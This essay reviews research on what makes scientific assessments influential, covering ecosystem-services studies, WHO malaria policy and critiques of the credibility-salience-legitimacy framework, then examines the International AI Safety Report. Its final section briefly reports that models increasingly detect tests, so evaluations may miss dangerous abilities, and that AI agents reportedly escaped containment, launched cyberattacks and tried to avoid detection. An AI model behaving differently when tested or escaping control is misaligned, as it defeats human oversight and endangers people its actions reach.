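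Judgements of salience, credibility and legitimacy are even harder to recover afterwards. Officials whose government acted on an assessment may call it relevant and sound to justify what they did, and officials who ignored one have a similar reason to call it irrelevant or biased. A researcher who interviews both groups will find that influential assessments scored higher on the three attributes, even if the scores had no effect on the decisions. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording what users think before anyone knows the outcome.

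The cases rule out the simplest explanation, that better science produces more influence. The scientific estimates of 1980 and 1985 were nearly the same, but the advice differed and was received differently. The acid rain case shows that an assessment can gain influence because the politics around it has changed. The Polish and Bulgarian case makes it plausible that consultation matters when political pressure is similar, although with only two countries, other differences between them could also explain the result.

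None of this establishes that an assessment must be seen as salient, credible and legitimate to have influence, or how much influence a better process adds. An organizer who copied the best-run of these assessments could reasonably hope for more influence, but could not tell how much more to expect, or whether any of it would come before the politics changed.

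## What have later studies found when they measured the three?

Since the Harvard project ended, other researchers have used surveys, statistics and interviews to measure salience, credibility and legitimacy, but few have checked whether the ratings predict what governments do. Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts (2016) did so in *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge*, and found that legitimacy was associated with an effect on policy more often than credibility or salience was.

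### Legitimacy ahead of credibility

Posner and his co-authors studied 15 projects around the world that had given decision makers research on ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature. All 15 came from the Natural Capital Project, a partnership of universities and conservation groups, and used its software, InVEST, which estimates how changes to land and coasts would affect those benefits. Because the research was similar in every case, differences in its impact probably had other causes.

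The University of Vermont's *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy* reports that a team surveyed decision makers about how they saw the science, had experts review the cases, and looked at contact by email, by phone and in meetings. The projects' results ranged from new laws on coastal preservation to better protection for species.

The team tested the three attributes, features of the process and the circumstances of each case against several measures of impact. Legitimacy, and the parts of the process that raise it, explained impact best. Contact with interested groups predicted impact better than perceived scientific credibility did. When researchers had met landowners, conservation groups and businesses, policymakers were more likely to see the findings as unbiased and as representing several points of view.

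This doesn't show that credibility is unimportant. There are at least three other ways to get such a result.

One possible explanation is that credibility hardly varied. Suppose 15 ministries rate a report from the same laboratory. All give it 8 or 9 out of 10 for credibility, but their ratings for legitimacy run from 2 to 9. Legitimacy may then predict which ministries used the report, while credibility predicts almost nothing, even if every ministry would have rejected a report that it rated 3 for credibility. This explanation is likely because every project in the study used the same software and came from the same organization. It is not certain, because officials in one country may have trusted InVEST more than officials in another. If this explanation is right, the result fits the Harvard team's threshold claim well, because all the projects had enough credibility and their influence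 depended on legitimacy.

Another explanation is the small sample, which certainly applies. With 15 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A study of this size would usually not detect a real but moderate effect of credibility, such as a correlation of 0.3. The team also tested many possible factors, so one or two may have reached significance by chance.

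The raters may also have known how each project turned out, since the team chose cases with different levels of impact and the decisions had already been made. Hindsight, which was also a problem for the Harvard project's interviews, should raise all three ratings where a government acted. It could raise legitimacy more than credibility, because a credibility rating already near the top of the scale has little room to rise. Hindsight is less likely to distort the number of meetings, but a government that already intends to act may make more time for researchers.

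Walther, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainties in ecosystem services assessments and their implications for decision support*, used a different method and found signs that all three attributes matter. They reviewed published papers on ecosystem services and looked for features that made a paper more likely to document uptake, which they defined as the potential use of its results by decision makers. Three kinds of feature made a significant difference:

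- The paper had a clear place in policy. It referred to a specific policy, aimed to inform a decision, or said where its results would enter the policy process.
- The researchers used more than one model.
- They involved interested groups in the work.

Walther and her co-authors connect the first with salience, the second with credibility and the third with legitimacy. Unlike the 15 InVEST projects, these papers varied in whether they used one model or several, so an effect of credibility was easier to detect.

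But this study used rough proxies for salience, credibility and legitimacy instead of asking users to rate them. An official may never learn how many models a team ran, so that number may not affect how credible the official finds the work. Involving farmers can make a study more relevant to them as well as fairer, so it doesn't indicate legitimacy alone. The study also took its measure of uptake from what the papers said. Researchers who work closely with a ministry are more likely both to name a policy and to mention that somebody might use the results, whether or not anyone does.

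### Are experts more credible when they work alone?

The Harvard team warned that involving users could make an assessment somewhat less credible, but a survey in the Netherlands found the opposite. McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, asked decision makers about 14 policy experiments (temporary field trials of a new policy or technique) on adaptation to climate change. In one, on the coast of North Holland, the organizers cut through the outer dunes to see whether natural processes could restore the area behind them without weakening the sea defences.

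McFadgen and Huitema sorted the experiments into three designs. In a "technocratic" experiment, experts work alone and hand over the results at the end. In a "boundary" experiment, officials, residents and others help plan the experiment and contribute their own knowledge. In an "advocacy" experiment, policymakers already know which policy they want and work with people who agree.

The researchers based their predictions on trade-offs in the earlier literature. They expected technocratic experiments to score high on credibility and low on salience. They expected boundary experiments to be very legitimate but only moderately credible, and advocacy experiments to be salient but neither credible nor legitimate.

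They emailed a survey to 510 council members and heads of policy departments in late 2014. Of the 164 who replied, 96 had heard of the experiment in their area, and 74 answered enough questions to be included. The survey had seven questions on credibility, nine on salience and five on legitimacy, all answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Design | Experiments | Respondents | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
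|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 5 | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Boundary | 3 | 15 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Advocacy | 6 | 35 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| All | 14 | 74 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Only three of the nine predictions were right. The experts who worked alone scored lowest on all three attributes, and significantly lower than the boundary experiments on credibility. Respondents had less confidence in these experts and found their questions less clear. McFadgen and Huitema conclude that decision makers find practical, local knowledge more believable than science alone.

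The advocacy experiments did surprisingly well on legitimacy, even though their design lets organizers keep critics out. McFadgen and Huitema suggest that there was little local conflict, so there were no critics to exclude. They add that a decision maker would know local people were unhappy only if someone protested. A good legitimacy score from officials may therefore be a poor measure of what people who didn't take part think.

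The boundary experiments' higher ratings come from only 15 people and three projects, so a single popular project could account for much of the difference. The statistical test compared individual respondents, although people who rate the same experiment are partly reacting to the same local events. People whose organization had started an experiment also rated it significantly higher on all three attributes.

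The average for salience is probably too high as well, because it leaves out respondents who had never heard of the experiment and whom it presumably did not influence. They made up about four in ten respondents, even though the researchers had deliberately started with council members responsible for the environment.

The main limitation is that the ratings were also the measure of influence. McFadgen and Huitema counted a good opinion of an experiment as influence because they thought an effect on actual decisions would be too hard to demonstrate. Their survey can show which designs officials prefer, but not whether officials act on the experiments they rate highly. Greenberg and co-authors, whom they cite, studied five social experiments in the United States and found no indication that the results had been decisive when governments chose whether to adopt the policies, because political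 reasons came first.

In *Credibility, salience, and legitimacy of boundary objects*, White, Wutich and colleagues (2010) asked water managers in Phoenix, Arizona, to evaluate WaterSim, an interactive model of water supply and demand. The managers saw it in a "decision theater", a room that surrounds its audience with the simulation. The researchers analysed the content of each person's comments and found that the managers were fairly critical of the model's validity, relevance and bias. These complaints correspond closely to credibility, salience and legitimacy, which suggests that the three terms describe how users think, or at least that users' comments fit them easily.

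The managers also differed in ways that revealed trade-offs among salience, credibility and legitimacy. A model that scientists build as a boundary object may therefore not become one for some of its users. Like the Dutch survey, the study recorded opinions but no decisions.

Another study in Phoenix, *Participatory geographic information systems*, examined how the three attributes changed and affected one another during a public information project at a boundary organization for water. It found that the theory of boundary organizations gives little guidance on how to make a boundary object and does not deal adequately with differences among policymakers. A single rating by "the users" could hide both problems. In *Evaluating Credibility, Legitimacy and Salience in a Participatory Modeling Project*, Bielicki, Kumar and Jackson-Smith (2025) note that evaluations of the three attributes are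 still relatively uncommon for projects on food, energy and water, which they studied in the US Midwest.

### Two ways to prevent malaria

Medicine is a hard test for the framework because the users of a medical assessment are often experts themselves, who might be expected to care only about the quality of the evidence. D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, compared how the World Health Organization (WHO) malaria programme dealt with two preventive treatments. They interviewed 29 people in 2014 and 2015, including funders, researchers, WHO staff and members of its advisory committees, and studied documents and their own notes from meetings.

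Both treatments give children a full dose of malaria medicine at set times, whether or not they are ill. The first was for infants, who would get the medicine at their routine vaccinations. A trial in Tanzania in 2001 found that it cut malaria cases by 59%. The researchers formed a consortium with money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and planned to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by 2006. They called the deadline the "green line", and one interviewee recalled that it had come to mean "green for go". A WHO employee belonged to the consortium, and the WHO itself ran a "Policy Platform" to prepare the consortium's evidence for review.

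A WHO committee backed the treatment in October 2006, but severe adverse reactions then appeared in new trials, and a year later the committee withdrew its recommendation and asked for more data. The Gates Foundation tried to speed up the process by commissioning a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine. Several interviewees said this irritated or even undermined the WHO. The committee endorsed the treatment in April 2009, eight years after the first trial.

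The second treatment was a monthly dose of medicine for children under five, given during the malaria season in places where most cases occur in a few months of the year. A trial in Senegal in 2006 found that it prevented 86% of cases. This time the researchers met informally with the WHO and the managers of national malaria programmes to find out what evidence a decision would need. They did not form a consortium with a policy goal. The WHO had also reformed its committees, so people knew who the members were and what they were supposed to do. The WHO recommended the treatment in March 2012, six years after the first trial, and participants described the process as a model.

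The interviewees' explanations involve all three attributes. The trials for older children took place in the region where governments would use the treatment, so the results were clearly relevant. The infant treatment was meant for the whole of sub-Saharan Africa, where drug resistance and malaria seasons vary, and some called it "the wrong drug… at the wrong time". People also saw the consortium as an advocate for its own product. One interviewee compared its dealings with the WHO to a "smoky dark room".

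In this case, a loss of legitimacy led to a loss of credibility, as suspicion about the researchers' motives made people doubt the data. Another interviewee explained that if you think researchers are selling something, you start to wonder whether they looked hard enough for adverse reactions.

D'Souza and Parkhurst conclude that good evidence was not enough, even for a committee of scientists, but the evidence was better for one treatment than for the other. When the WHO combined the trials, the infant treatment prevented about 30% of cases and the seasonal treatment 75%. D'Souza and Parkhurst point out that the seasonal trials all took place under similar conditions, so their results were bound to be more consistent, and that health authorities widely recommend other measures with moderate effects. Even so, a committee that considered only medical benefit and safety would have had good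 reasons to hesitate over the infant treatment and approve the seasonal one quickly.

Both treatments also got a WHO recommendation in the end. The comparison therefore shows that distrust can make a decision slower and more unpleasant, but not that an assessment will fail without legitimacy. The interviews took place after everyone knew which process had gone well, and D'Souza had co-written a 2012 article on the new committee system, so prior knowledge could have influenced both the interviewees and the research team.

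### What the WHO's own staff think

Staff who organize expert committees at the WHO see the three attributes as connected, much as Cash and colleagues described. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, analysed 2016 interviews with 35 senior staff at its Geneva headquarters. The questions included which single design feature was most important for each attribute. Staff reported that these choices were closely linked and often forced them to trade one attribute against another. For example, bringing in people with the power to act on the advice could threaten the independence of the science.

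They thought an independent committee needs distance from the WHO, from its members' employers and from the governments that receive its advice. Some said the WHO checked members' financial interests but paid too little attention to other loyalties, such as those of a member whose charity runs the kind of project under review.

Such a conflict arose during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when a measure to protect the quality of the WHO's expert advice made the process look less fair. The WHO kept secret the names of the experts who advised it on declaring the pandemic. Margaret Chan, who then led the WHO, said this was to protect them from commercial and other influences. The *British Medical Journal* criticized the secrecy and the failure to disclose the experts' interests. An official review later found no evidence that commercial interests had affected the decisions, but recommended that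 the WHO disclose the names and relevant relationships of such advisers in future.

Interviewees also described a purpose that the framework does not include. One employee said that the WHO sometimes convened a committee for "political cover" rather than for technical advice. Another described adding a note to controversial reports saying that they contained the experts' opinions and not necessarily the WHO's. In such cases the WHO may benefit from the committee's credibility even if no one follows its advice.

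Gopinathan and colleagues did not interview the ministries or doctors who use the advice, so their study is mostly evidence about the people who run committees. They also did not measure whether better-designed committees had more effect. They describe the link between the three attributes and effectiveness as an assumption of the framework, and they adopt it in their own study. They looked for design features that could serve as standards of quality, relevance and legitimacy regardless of what outsiders thought, whereas the Harvard team held that each user judges these qualities for herself.

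### All three, mainly legitimacy, or neither?

Cash and colleagues claimed that information requires all three attributes. The later studies differ in whether they could test that claim at all.

| Study | Basis for the judgements | Effect on decisions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and colleagues | Surveys and expert review of 15 projects | Several measures of policy impact | Legitimacy most often went with impact |
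| Walther and colleagues | Features of published papers | Potential use, as documented in the papers | Stand-ins for all three went with uptake |
| McFadgen and Huitema | 74 Dutch decision makers | Not measured | Experts working alone scored lowest |
| White and colleagues | Phoenix water managers | Not measured | Criticism on all three |
| D'Souza and Parkhurst | 29 people involved in two malaria policies | A WHO recommendation in both cases | Interviewees cited all three |
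| Gopinathan and colleagues | 35 WHO staff | Not measured | Frequent trade-offs among the three |

None of the studies establishes that salience, credibility and legitimacy are all necessary for influence. To support that claim, a researcher would have to look through many assessments, including some bad ones, and find none that had influence while lacking one of the three. An average effect in a regression doesn't show whether such exceptions exist. The samples also contain little that users thought unsound. In the Dutch survey, even the lowest-rated design scored 3.9 out of 5 for credibility, and both malaria treatments were backed by randomized trials. The most obvious counterexample would be a shoddy report that a minister used because it suited her, and a sample of serious research projects is unlikely to include one.

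The evidence that legitimacy matters most comes mainly from Posner and colleagues' 15 projects. The malaria interviews are consistent with that idea, but also with the simpler explanation that one treatment worked better. In a sample of equally fair assessments that differed in how well they fitted an upcoming decision, salience would probably have looked most important. An organizer would therefore do better to find out which attribute her audience doubts most than to put legitimacy first everywhere.

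The three attributes may still influence decisions. Two studies with different methods found that at least some of them, or reasonable stand-ins, were associated with policy impact or uptake. Officials, scientists and water managers in several countries also complained about relevance, soundness and fairness when researchers asked for their views. There is still no study that records users' ratings before a decision, covers far more than 15 assessments, and includes some that the users distrust.

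## What do critics say is wrong with the framework?

Critics often call the Harvard framework CRELE, after credibility, relevance (another word for salience) and legitimacy. They doubt how much the three terms explain, though few deny that users care about relevance, soundness and fairness. Some of their doubts are about the words themselves.

### One word, several meanings

*Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces* (Heink, Marquard and colleagues, 2015) calls the three concepts "hazy" and finds that they have a variety of meanings. Researchers still use them to evaluate the bodies that connect science with environmental policy and to explain what makes those bodies effective. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about whether the same body is credible and both be right under their own definitions.

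Hansson and Polk (2018), in *Assessing the impact of transdisciplinary research*, used interviews and project documents to study five projects in which academics worked with people outside universities. They found that salience, credibility and legitimacy provided useful insights but were inadequate for evaluating a project's impact. Belcher, Ramirez and colleagues, in *A response to Hansson and Polk (2018)*, replied that the study had tested different concepts from the original ones. The two groups defined credibility, for example, very differently.

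| Whose definition | What "credibility" means | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues | A user thinks the information is plausible and technically adequate | The user's opinion |
| Belcher's earlier guide to evaluating research | The findings are robust and the sources dependable | The research |
| Hansson and Polk | Mainly respect and exchange between the people in the project | Relations inside the project |

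Suppose hydrologists and council engineers spend two years on a flood map and come to respect each other. The map is accurate, but residents do not believe it. The project is credible by the second and third definitions, but not by the first if the residents are the users. The second and third definitions would not help an evaluator explain why residents ignored the map.

Belcher and colleagues think researchers should define the terms carefully and apply them to users' judgements of the results. They have a good case, because the Harvard team said plainly whose judgement it meant. Yet Belcher, in a guide he says follows that team, defines credibility as a quality of the research. If even the framework's defenders switch between what users think and what is true, readers should check which of these a study measured before comparing it with another study.

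### Could any case refute the claim?

Almost every large assessment attracts some complaints that it came too late, relied on a doubtful model or left somebody out. If the assessment fails, a researcher can pick one of these complaints and conclude that the assessment lacked salience, credibility or legitimacy. If it succeeds, she can say that the people complaining were not the audience that mattered, or that the threshold was low for this issue. This reasoning is circular because she uses the outcome to judge the attributes that are supposed to explain it.

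The framework's undefined thresholds make this easier, but the circularity comes from working backwards. A researcher could avoid it by collecting the evidence before anyone knows the result. She would need to:

- name the decision and the people who will make it;
- ask those people to rate the assessment, with separate questions about accuracy and fairness;
- set the threshold in advance, perhaps from earlier cases;
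- have someone who has not seen the ratings judge later whether the assessment changed the decision.

Suppose she does this with 100 ministries, and 30 of them rate an assessment below the threshold for legitimacy. If all three attributes are necessary, as the stronger version of the Harvard claim holds, the assessment will change policy in none of the 30. One or two exceptions might be errors in the ratings, but 12 would make the stronger version very hard to defend. The weaker version, that the three attributes make influence more likely, could still be true if the assessment changed policy in 50 of the other 70 ministries.

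Belcher and colleagues describe a cheaper approach, in which evaluators work out what the intended users need and judge a project's design before it starts, so the result can't affect the score. However, this relies on a guess about what users will think, and a wrong prediction might mean only that the evaluators misjudged the users.

### Is something missing from the list?

Sarkki and colleagues argued in a 2015 paper on biodiversity that an assessment may have no impact even if its organizers work hard on all three attributes, and that people inside and outside an advisory body may still dismiss it as irrelevant, unsound or unfair. They proposed a fourth attribute, "iterativity", for continuous exchange in several directions between science, policy and society. They also identified 14 features and lessons that help explain how such bodies turn out.

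The Harvard team also wanted repeated exchange, but iterativity differs in kind from salience, credibility and legitimacy. Those three are judgements that users make, and organizers arrange repeated exchange partly to improve them, so iterativity may belong among their causes. Sarkki and colleagues are still right that the judgements change. A ministry that found a report highly relevant in January may have no use for it after an election in June, and a single survey would miss the change.

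Dunn and Laing (2017) challenged the framework more directly in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*. After more than 70 interviews with policymakers about urban water, they concluded that the framework mostly reflects how scientists see the problem and poorly predicts what concerns policymakers. Four other criteria summarized those concerns better: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility (ACTA). Dunn and Laing say that ACTA effectively counts relevance twice. Credibility and legitimacy were much lower priorities for the policymakers.

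Part of the disagreement is about labels, because salience already seems to cover some of the proposed additions. The Harvard team treated bad timing as a failure of salience, and information that a manager cannot apply to her own river is hardly salient to her. The case for adding accessibility is stronger, because the 2002 definition of salience does not require a report to be easy to understand.

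The low ranking of credibility and legitimacy is harder to explain away, but interviews may understate how much both matter. Someone choosing a restaurant may talk about price and distance but not food poisoning, because she assumes the food is safe. Officials who get their research from universities and public agencies may likewise assume it is sound. They may also worry little about legitimacy because they make the decision themselves. A household that pays for a new reservoir and was never consulted might put fairness first.

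Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied to Dunn and Laing that a framework should not be judged on interviews of this kind alone. He argued that they had fallen into some of the ambiguities that often come with CRELE and overlooked others within it. He also warned of dangers in using ACTA instead. A consultant's report, for example, could be applicable, comprehensive, timely and easy to read, and still contain invented figures. Tangney concluded that CRELE is flawed but at least points to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

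Dunn and Laing asked what makes research influential, while Tangney's conclusion is about what public decision makers ought to value, so both could be right. But if, as this defence suggests, credibility and legitimacy are mainly standards that officials ought to apply, the framework explains less of what officials do.

### How much is enough?

In *From regional climate models to usable information* (2024), the philosopher Julie Jebeile does not say how much salience, credibility or legitimacy information needs before people can use it. Her example, the climate scenarios that Swiss scientists published in 2018, shows why that matters.

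The scientists started with European simulations that divided the map into squares 12 kilometres wide. These were too coarse for studying local effects in a mountainous country, so the scientists used statistics to produce a grid with squares 2 kilometres wide. Their method assumed that the relationship between the average for a large square and the conditions at one place within it would stay the same as the climate changed. They then converted temperature and rainfall into more usable measures, such as drought and heat stress.

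A 2018 comparison matched Swiss cities' future climates with the present climates of other cities. An earlier Swiss report had likened Zurich's temperatures in 2050, under strong warming, to Turin's when the report was written. Most people can picture that more easily than a probability distribution. But the 2018 comparison used only seasonal averages of temperature and rainfall, left out sunshine, and covered only 2,471 places in Europe.

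Each of these steps made the information more salient but also more uncertain. Jebeile concludes that scientists who work down from global models can maximize salience "only at the sacrifice of credibility", although they can increase legitimacy without losing credibility. She says the trade-off between salience and credibility "calls for optimisation". But the Swiss scientists cannot find the best balance unless they know how much credibility they can give up before users reject the results. The framework gives them no way to decide whether to stop at the 12-kilometre squares, the 2-kilometre squares or the comparison with Turin.

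A defender can reply that no single threshold would suit everyone. A farmer choosing a crop for next year can tolerate more uncertainty than an engineer designing a dam. Jebeile cites a proposal by Parker and Lusk that climate services should ask users which errors they most want to avoid. An engineer who would rather build too high than risk a flood could then get projections from a method less likely to underestimate rainfall.

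This helps scientists choose a method but does not locate the threshold. A researcher could find it by showing similar users the same projection with narrower or wider ranges of uncertainty and recording the range at which they stop using it. Jebeile equates more uncertainty with less credibility, but users may find an honest range more believable than one precise number. If so, they would see a milder trade-off than scientists do.

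### Influence is not truth

An assessment can persuade its users and still be wrong, as happened with the optimistic cod assessments in Newfoundland. Users can misjudge an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy.

People can perceive a process as more or less fair than it is. Adding a token name to the author list can make it look fairer. People who know a panel only from a hostile newspaper may think it is rigged, even if it listens carefully to everyone.

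Assessors can also win acceptance by softening their findings. Suppose scientists calculate a 30% chance that a city's reservoir will run dry within ten years. The water company objects, and after negotiations they agree on a summary that reads supplies "may come under pressure". The company now regards the process as fair, and councillors trust the findings more because nobody disputes them. The ratings for legitimacy and credibility rise, but the council no longer knows about the 30% risk.

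The framework partly accounts for this. A vague warning is harder to act on, so some users may find the summary less salient, and the scientists may protest in public and damage its credibility. But these corrections depend on someone knowing what the summary left out. Readers of an IPCC summary can compare it with the scientists' full report, which they couldn't do with an assessment that published only the negotiated text.

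In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce (2023) distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Their report for the British Academy drew on earlier research, workshops, an analysis of social media, and case studies of clean air zones, genetically modified crops and monkeypox. They found that using science does not in itself make people trust a policy more. People can hear the same evidence from the same person and react differently, because they have different histories and values.

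People trust institutions, leaders and processes that seem competent, honest and fair. Oliver and Pearce therefore want scientists and governments to become more trustworthy instead of asking the public to be more trusting. This is good advice, but their definition of trustworthiness undermines it somewhat. They describe trustworthy institutions as those "seen to be" competent, honest and responsible, a standard an institution could meet by hiding its mistakes well.

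The objection is weak against the framework as a description but strong against careless use of it as advice. According to the framework, users act on information they regard as relevant, sound and fair. This could be true even if their judgements are often wrong, and it would apply to a misleading report as much as to an honest one. Advice to make information seem more relevant, sound and fair to users is good only if the findings are sound and the process really is fair. A company that wanted to delay regulation could follow the same advice by recruiting respected scientists, inviting its critics to a few meetings and releasing its report just before a vote.

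An assessor who accepts the framework still needs a standard for what she will not compromise on. She might agree to change the chapter order, the examples or the publication date to satisfy a government, but refuse to remove a well-supported finding. The Harvard team's research can help her predict how much influence she may lose by refusing, but it doesn't show whether she should accept that loss.

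### Audiences that trust different experts

In a polarized country, information that makes a report more credible to one group may make it less credible to another. *Believing to belong*, a philosophy essay, argues that people sometimes accept what a source tells them even when they think the source is inaccurate, because they want to belong to a group. If this also happens with assessments, credibility is not always necessary for influence. For example, a politician might support a report because her party does, while privately doubting its figures.

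Levy is more hopeful in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters*. He argues that fewer people hold bizarre beliefs than surveys suggest, and that nearly everyone forms beliefs by reasonably trusting some sources over others. If he is right, credibility works much as the Harvard team described, and people who reject an assessment have usually trusted someone else. Assessors would then need to reach them through people they already trust.

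Cash, lead author on the 2002 paper that set out the three terms, defended the framework with Belloy in a 2020 paper on "post-truth" politics and other new pressures. They claimed only that "tentative explorations suggest utility", and offered hypotheses for others to test. One was that more explicit efforts to link the local and global levels would increase salience, credibility and legitimacy, and so connect knowledge more closely with action.

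The journal published the reviews of Cash and Belloy's draft, and two of the three reviewers questioned how it handled the post-truth problem. One, who used the framework in their own work, was "most skeptical" of the draft's hypothesis on this point, because people can disregard evidence that others consider vital. The other warned that readers might see the paper as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework". This reviewer thought the draft paid too much attention to credibility and too little to legitimacy issues, such as the hidden money behind many attacks on science. They also doubted that an open process and clear communication would be enough, since people's values affect how they respond to scientific information.

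In response, Cash and Belloy added some acknowledgement of the framework's critics and much more on how legitimacy and credibility interact. They also outlined ways to test their ideas, including comparative case studies of the links between local and global decisions. The second reviewer was satisfied. However, case studies that begin after an assessment has succeeded or failed would have the same circularity problem as the original ones. In a polarized country, researchers would also have to survey each group separately and in advance, because an average for the whole public could hide one group that trusts the assessment completely and another that rejects it.

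## How does the International AI Safety Report measure up to the three conditions?

Scientists, rather than governments, decide the final content of the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the risks of general-purpose AI. Such systems, including ChatGPT, can perform a wide variety of tasks. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed in November 2023 to support the report. The UK government, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who has won the Turing Award, the field's best-known prize.

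Nobody appears to have surveyed officials about whether they find the report salient, credible and legitimate. The available evidence is less direct and consists of the rules for producing the report, the contents of each edition, and what governments have done since.

### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, and the government said the IPCC's practice had helped inspire them. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope and wording. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) handles administration and advises the chair on how to make the text suitable for policymakers.

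Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one member. The panel meets at least twice during work on each edition and comments on drafts. The chair tries to reach consensus but decides alone if that fails. Members who still disagree can have their views printed in a footnote or appendix. For the latest edition, outside specialists, companies and campaign groups also reviewed drafts, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

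Panel members therefore have much less power than delegates at an IPCC approval session. Saudi Arabia could keep a line about fossil fuels out of an IPCC summary, but its nominee on the AI panel could only add an objection. This protects the findings from political bargaining, but no government has agreed to the wording, so a minister can dismiss a finding as the opinion of Bengio and his colleagues.

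There have been three editions, each timed for an international summit on AI.

| Edition | Summit | Experts | Who nominated panel members | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Seoul | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | First edition, written in six months |
| January 2025 | Paris | 96 | The same, plus the OECD | Companies reviewed drafts |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Narrower scope; no US nominee |

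The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries.

### The evidence dilemma

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" that makes AI unusually hard to govern. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, but if they wait, they may be unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. The main aim of the next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was to help policymakers deal with this dilemma.

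In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them with extra safeguards. A government could have required stricter safeguards at once, although nobody knew how much the models would help someone who also needed materials and a laboratory. Or it could have waited for better evidence, but in the worst case that evidence would have been an attack.

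The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular warning signs appear, or regulators can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both still depend on tests, which have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

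The dilemma also makes salience and credibility hard to combine. Officials most need advice about risks that have not yet materialized, but the evidence is weakest for these risks. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is most acute "where scientific understanding is thinnest". The edition is more useful to an official deciding about such a risk than a survey of well-established harms would be, but the official has to accept weaker evidence.

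A related problem is that AI advances faster than an annual report can track. Work on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report appeared in late January, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had done far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests. Bengio added a note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the experts wrote their risk assessments. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, later introduced the first of two shorter "Key Updates". The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025 and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

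The 2026 edition is also partly out of date. It said that current systems lacked the capabilities for a "loss of control", which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* reported that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents may not meet the definition, but an official who read only the February edition would not know about them.

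### Which governments need this information?

The report is most obviously salient to the European Union and to governments that can regulate the leading developers or test their models, such as those of the United States, China and the United Kingdom. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) warned that many countries worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI. These include low-income countries, but also China and France, which want to expand their own AI industries. A report on the dangers of the most advanced systems could frustrate such governments by seeming to set the wrong priority.

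The 2026 edition's narrower scope probably made this problem worse. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the "AI divide" between countries with the computing power to develop AI and those without it. The 2026 edition has no separate section on any of these. Bengio and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating the work of others, including the new UN AI panel. Yet India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and called for fair access to computing power and data.

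A country with no large AI company may still need the report. Kenya can do little about how a Californian company trains its models, but it can prepare its hospitals and banks for criminals who use those models. The 2026 edition adds a section on resilience measures, such as strengthening critical infrastructure. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about which of these measures work, so a Kenyan official may learn more about the threat than about how to respond to it.

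The rules also forbid policy recommendations. This should help keep the experts out of political disputes, as some of the practitioners at the Copenhagen workshop would have advised. But the experts came close to making a mild recommendation in the conclusion of the interim edition, where they wrote that the precautionary principle implied "an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

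### Can readers trust the evidence?

Officials who cannot check the science can look at who did the work. The 2026 edition's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, whose frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Readers from either camp can find someone they already trust. Pouget and colleagues called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks, though their judgement is not entirely independent, since one of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had also helped write that edition.

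The experts may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. Pouget and colleagues explain that researchers often publish important results outside peer-reviewed journals because the field moves so quickly. Limiting the experts to peer-reviewed work would have made the report more conventional but out of date.

Reliance on AI companies is a more serious weakness. In the reference list, an asterisk marks any source that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. The 2026 edition names 12 language models as examples, and for 11 of them the source has an asterisk. This is unsurprising for product descriptions, but it matters more when the same companies supply evidence of danger. Much of what the 2026 edition reports about criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks comes from the companies' own security analyses, and the companies decided to add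 biological safeguards after their own tests. A company may play down a risk to avoid regulation, or emphasize it to make its product seem powerful. The asterisk shows where a claim came from, but readers usually cannot see the data behind it.

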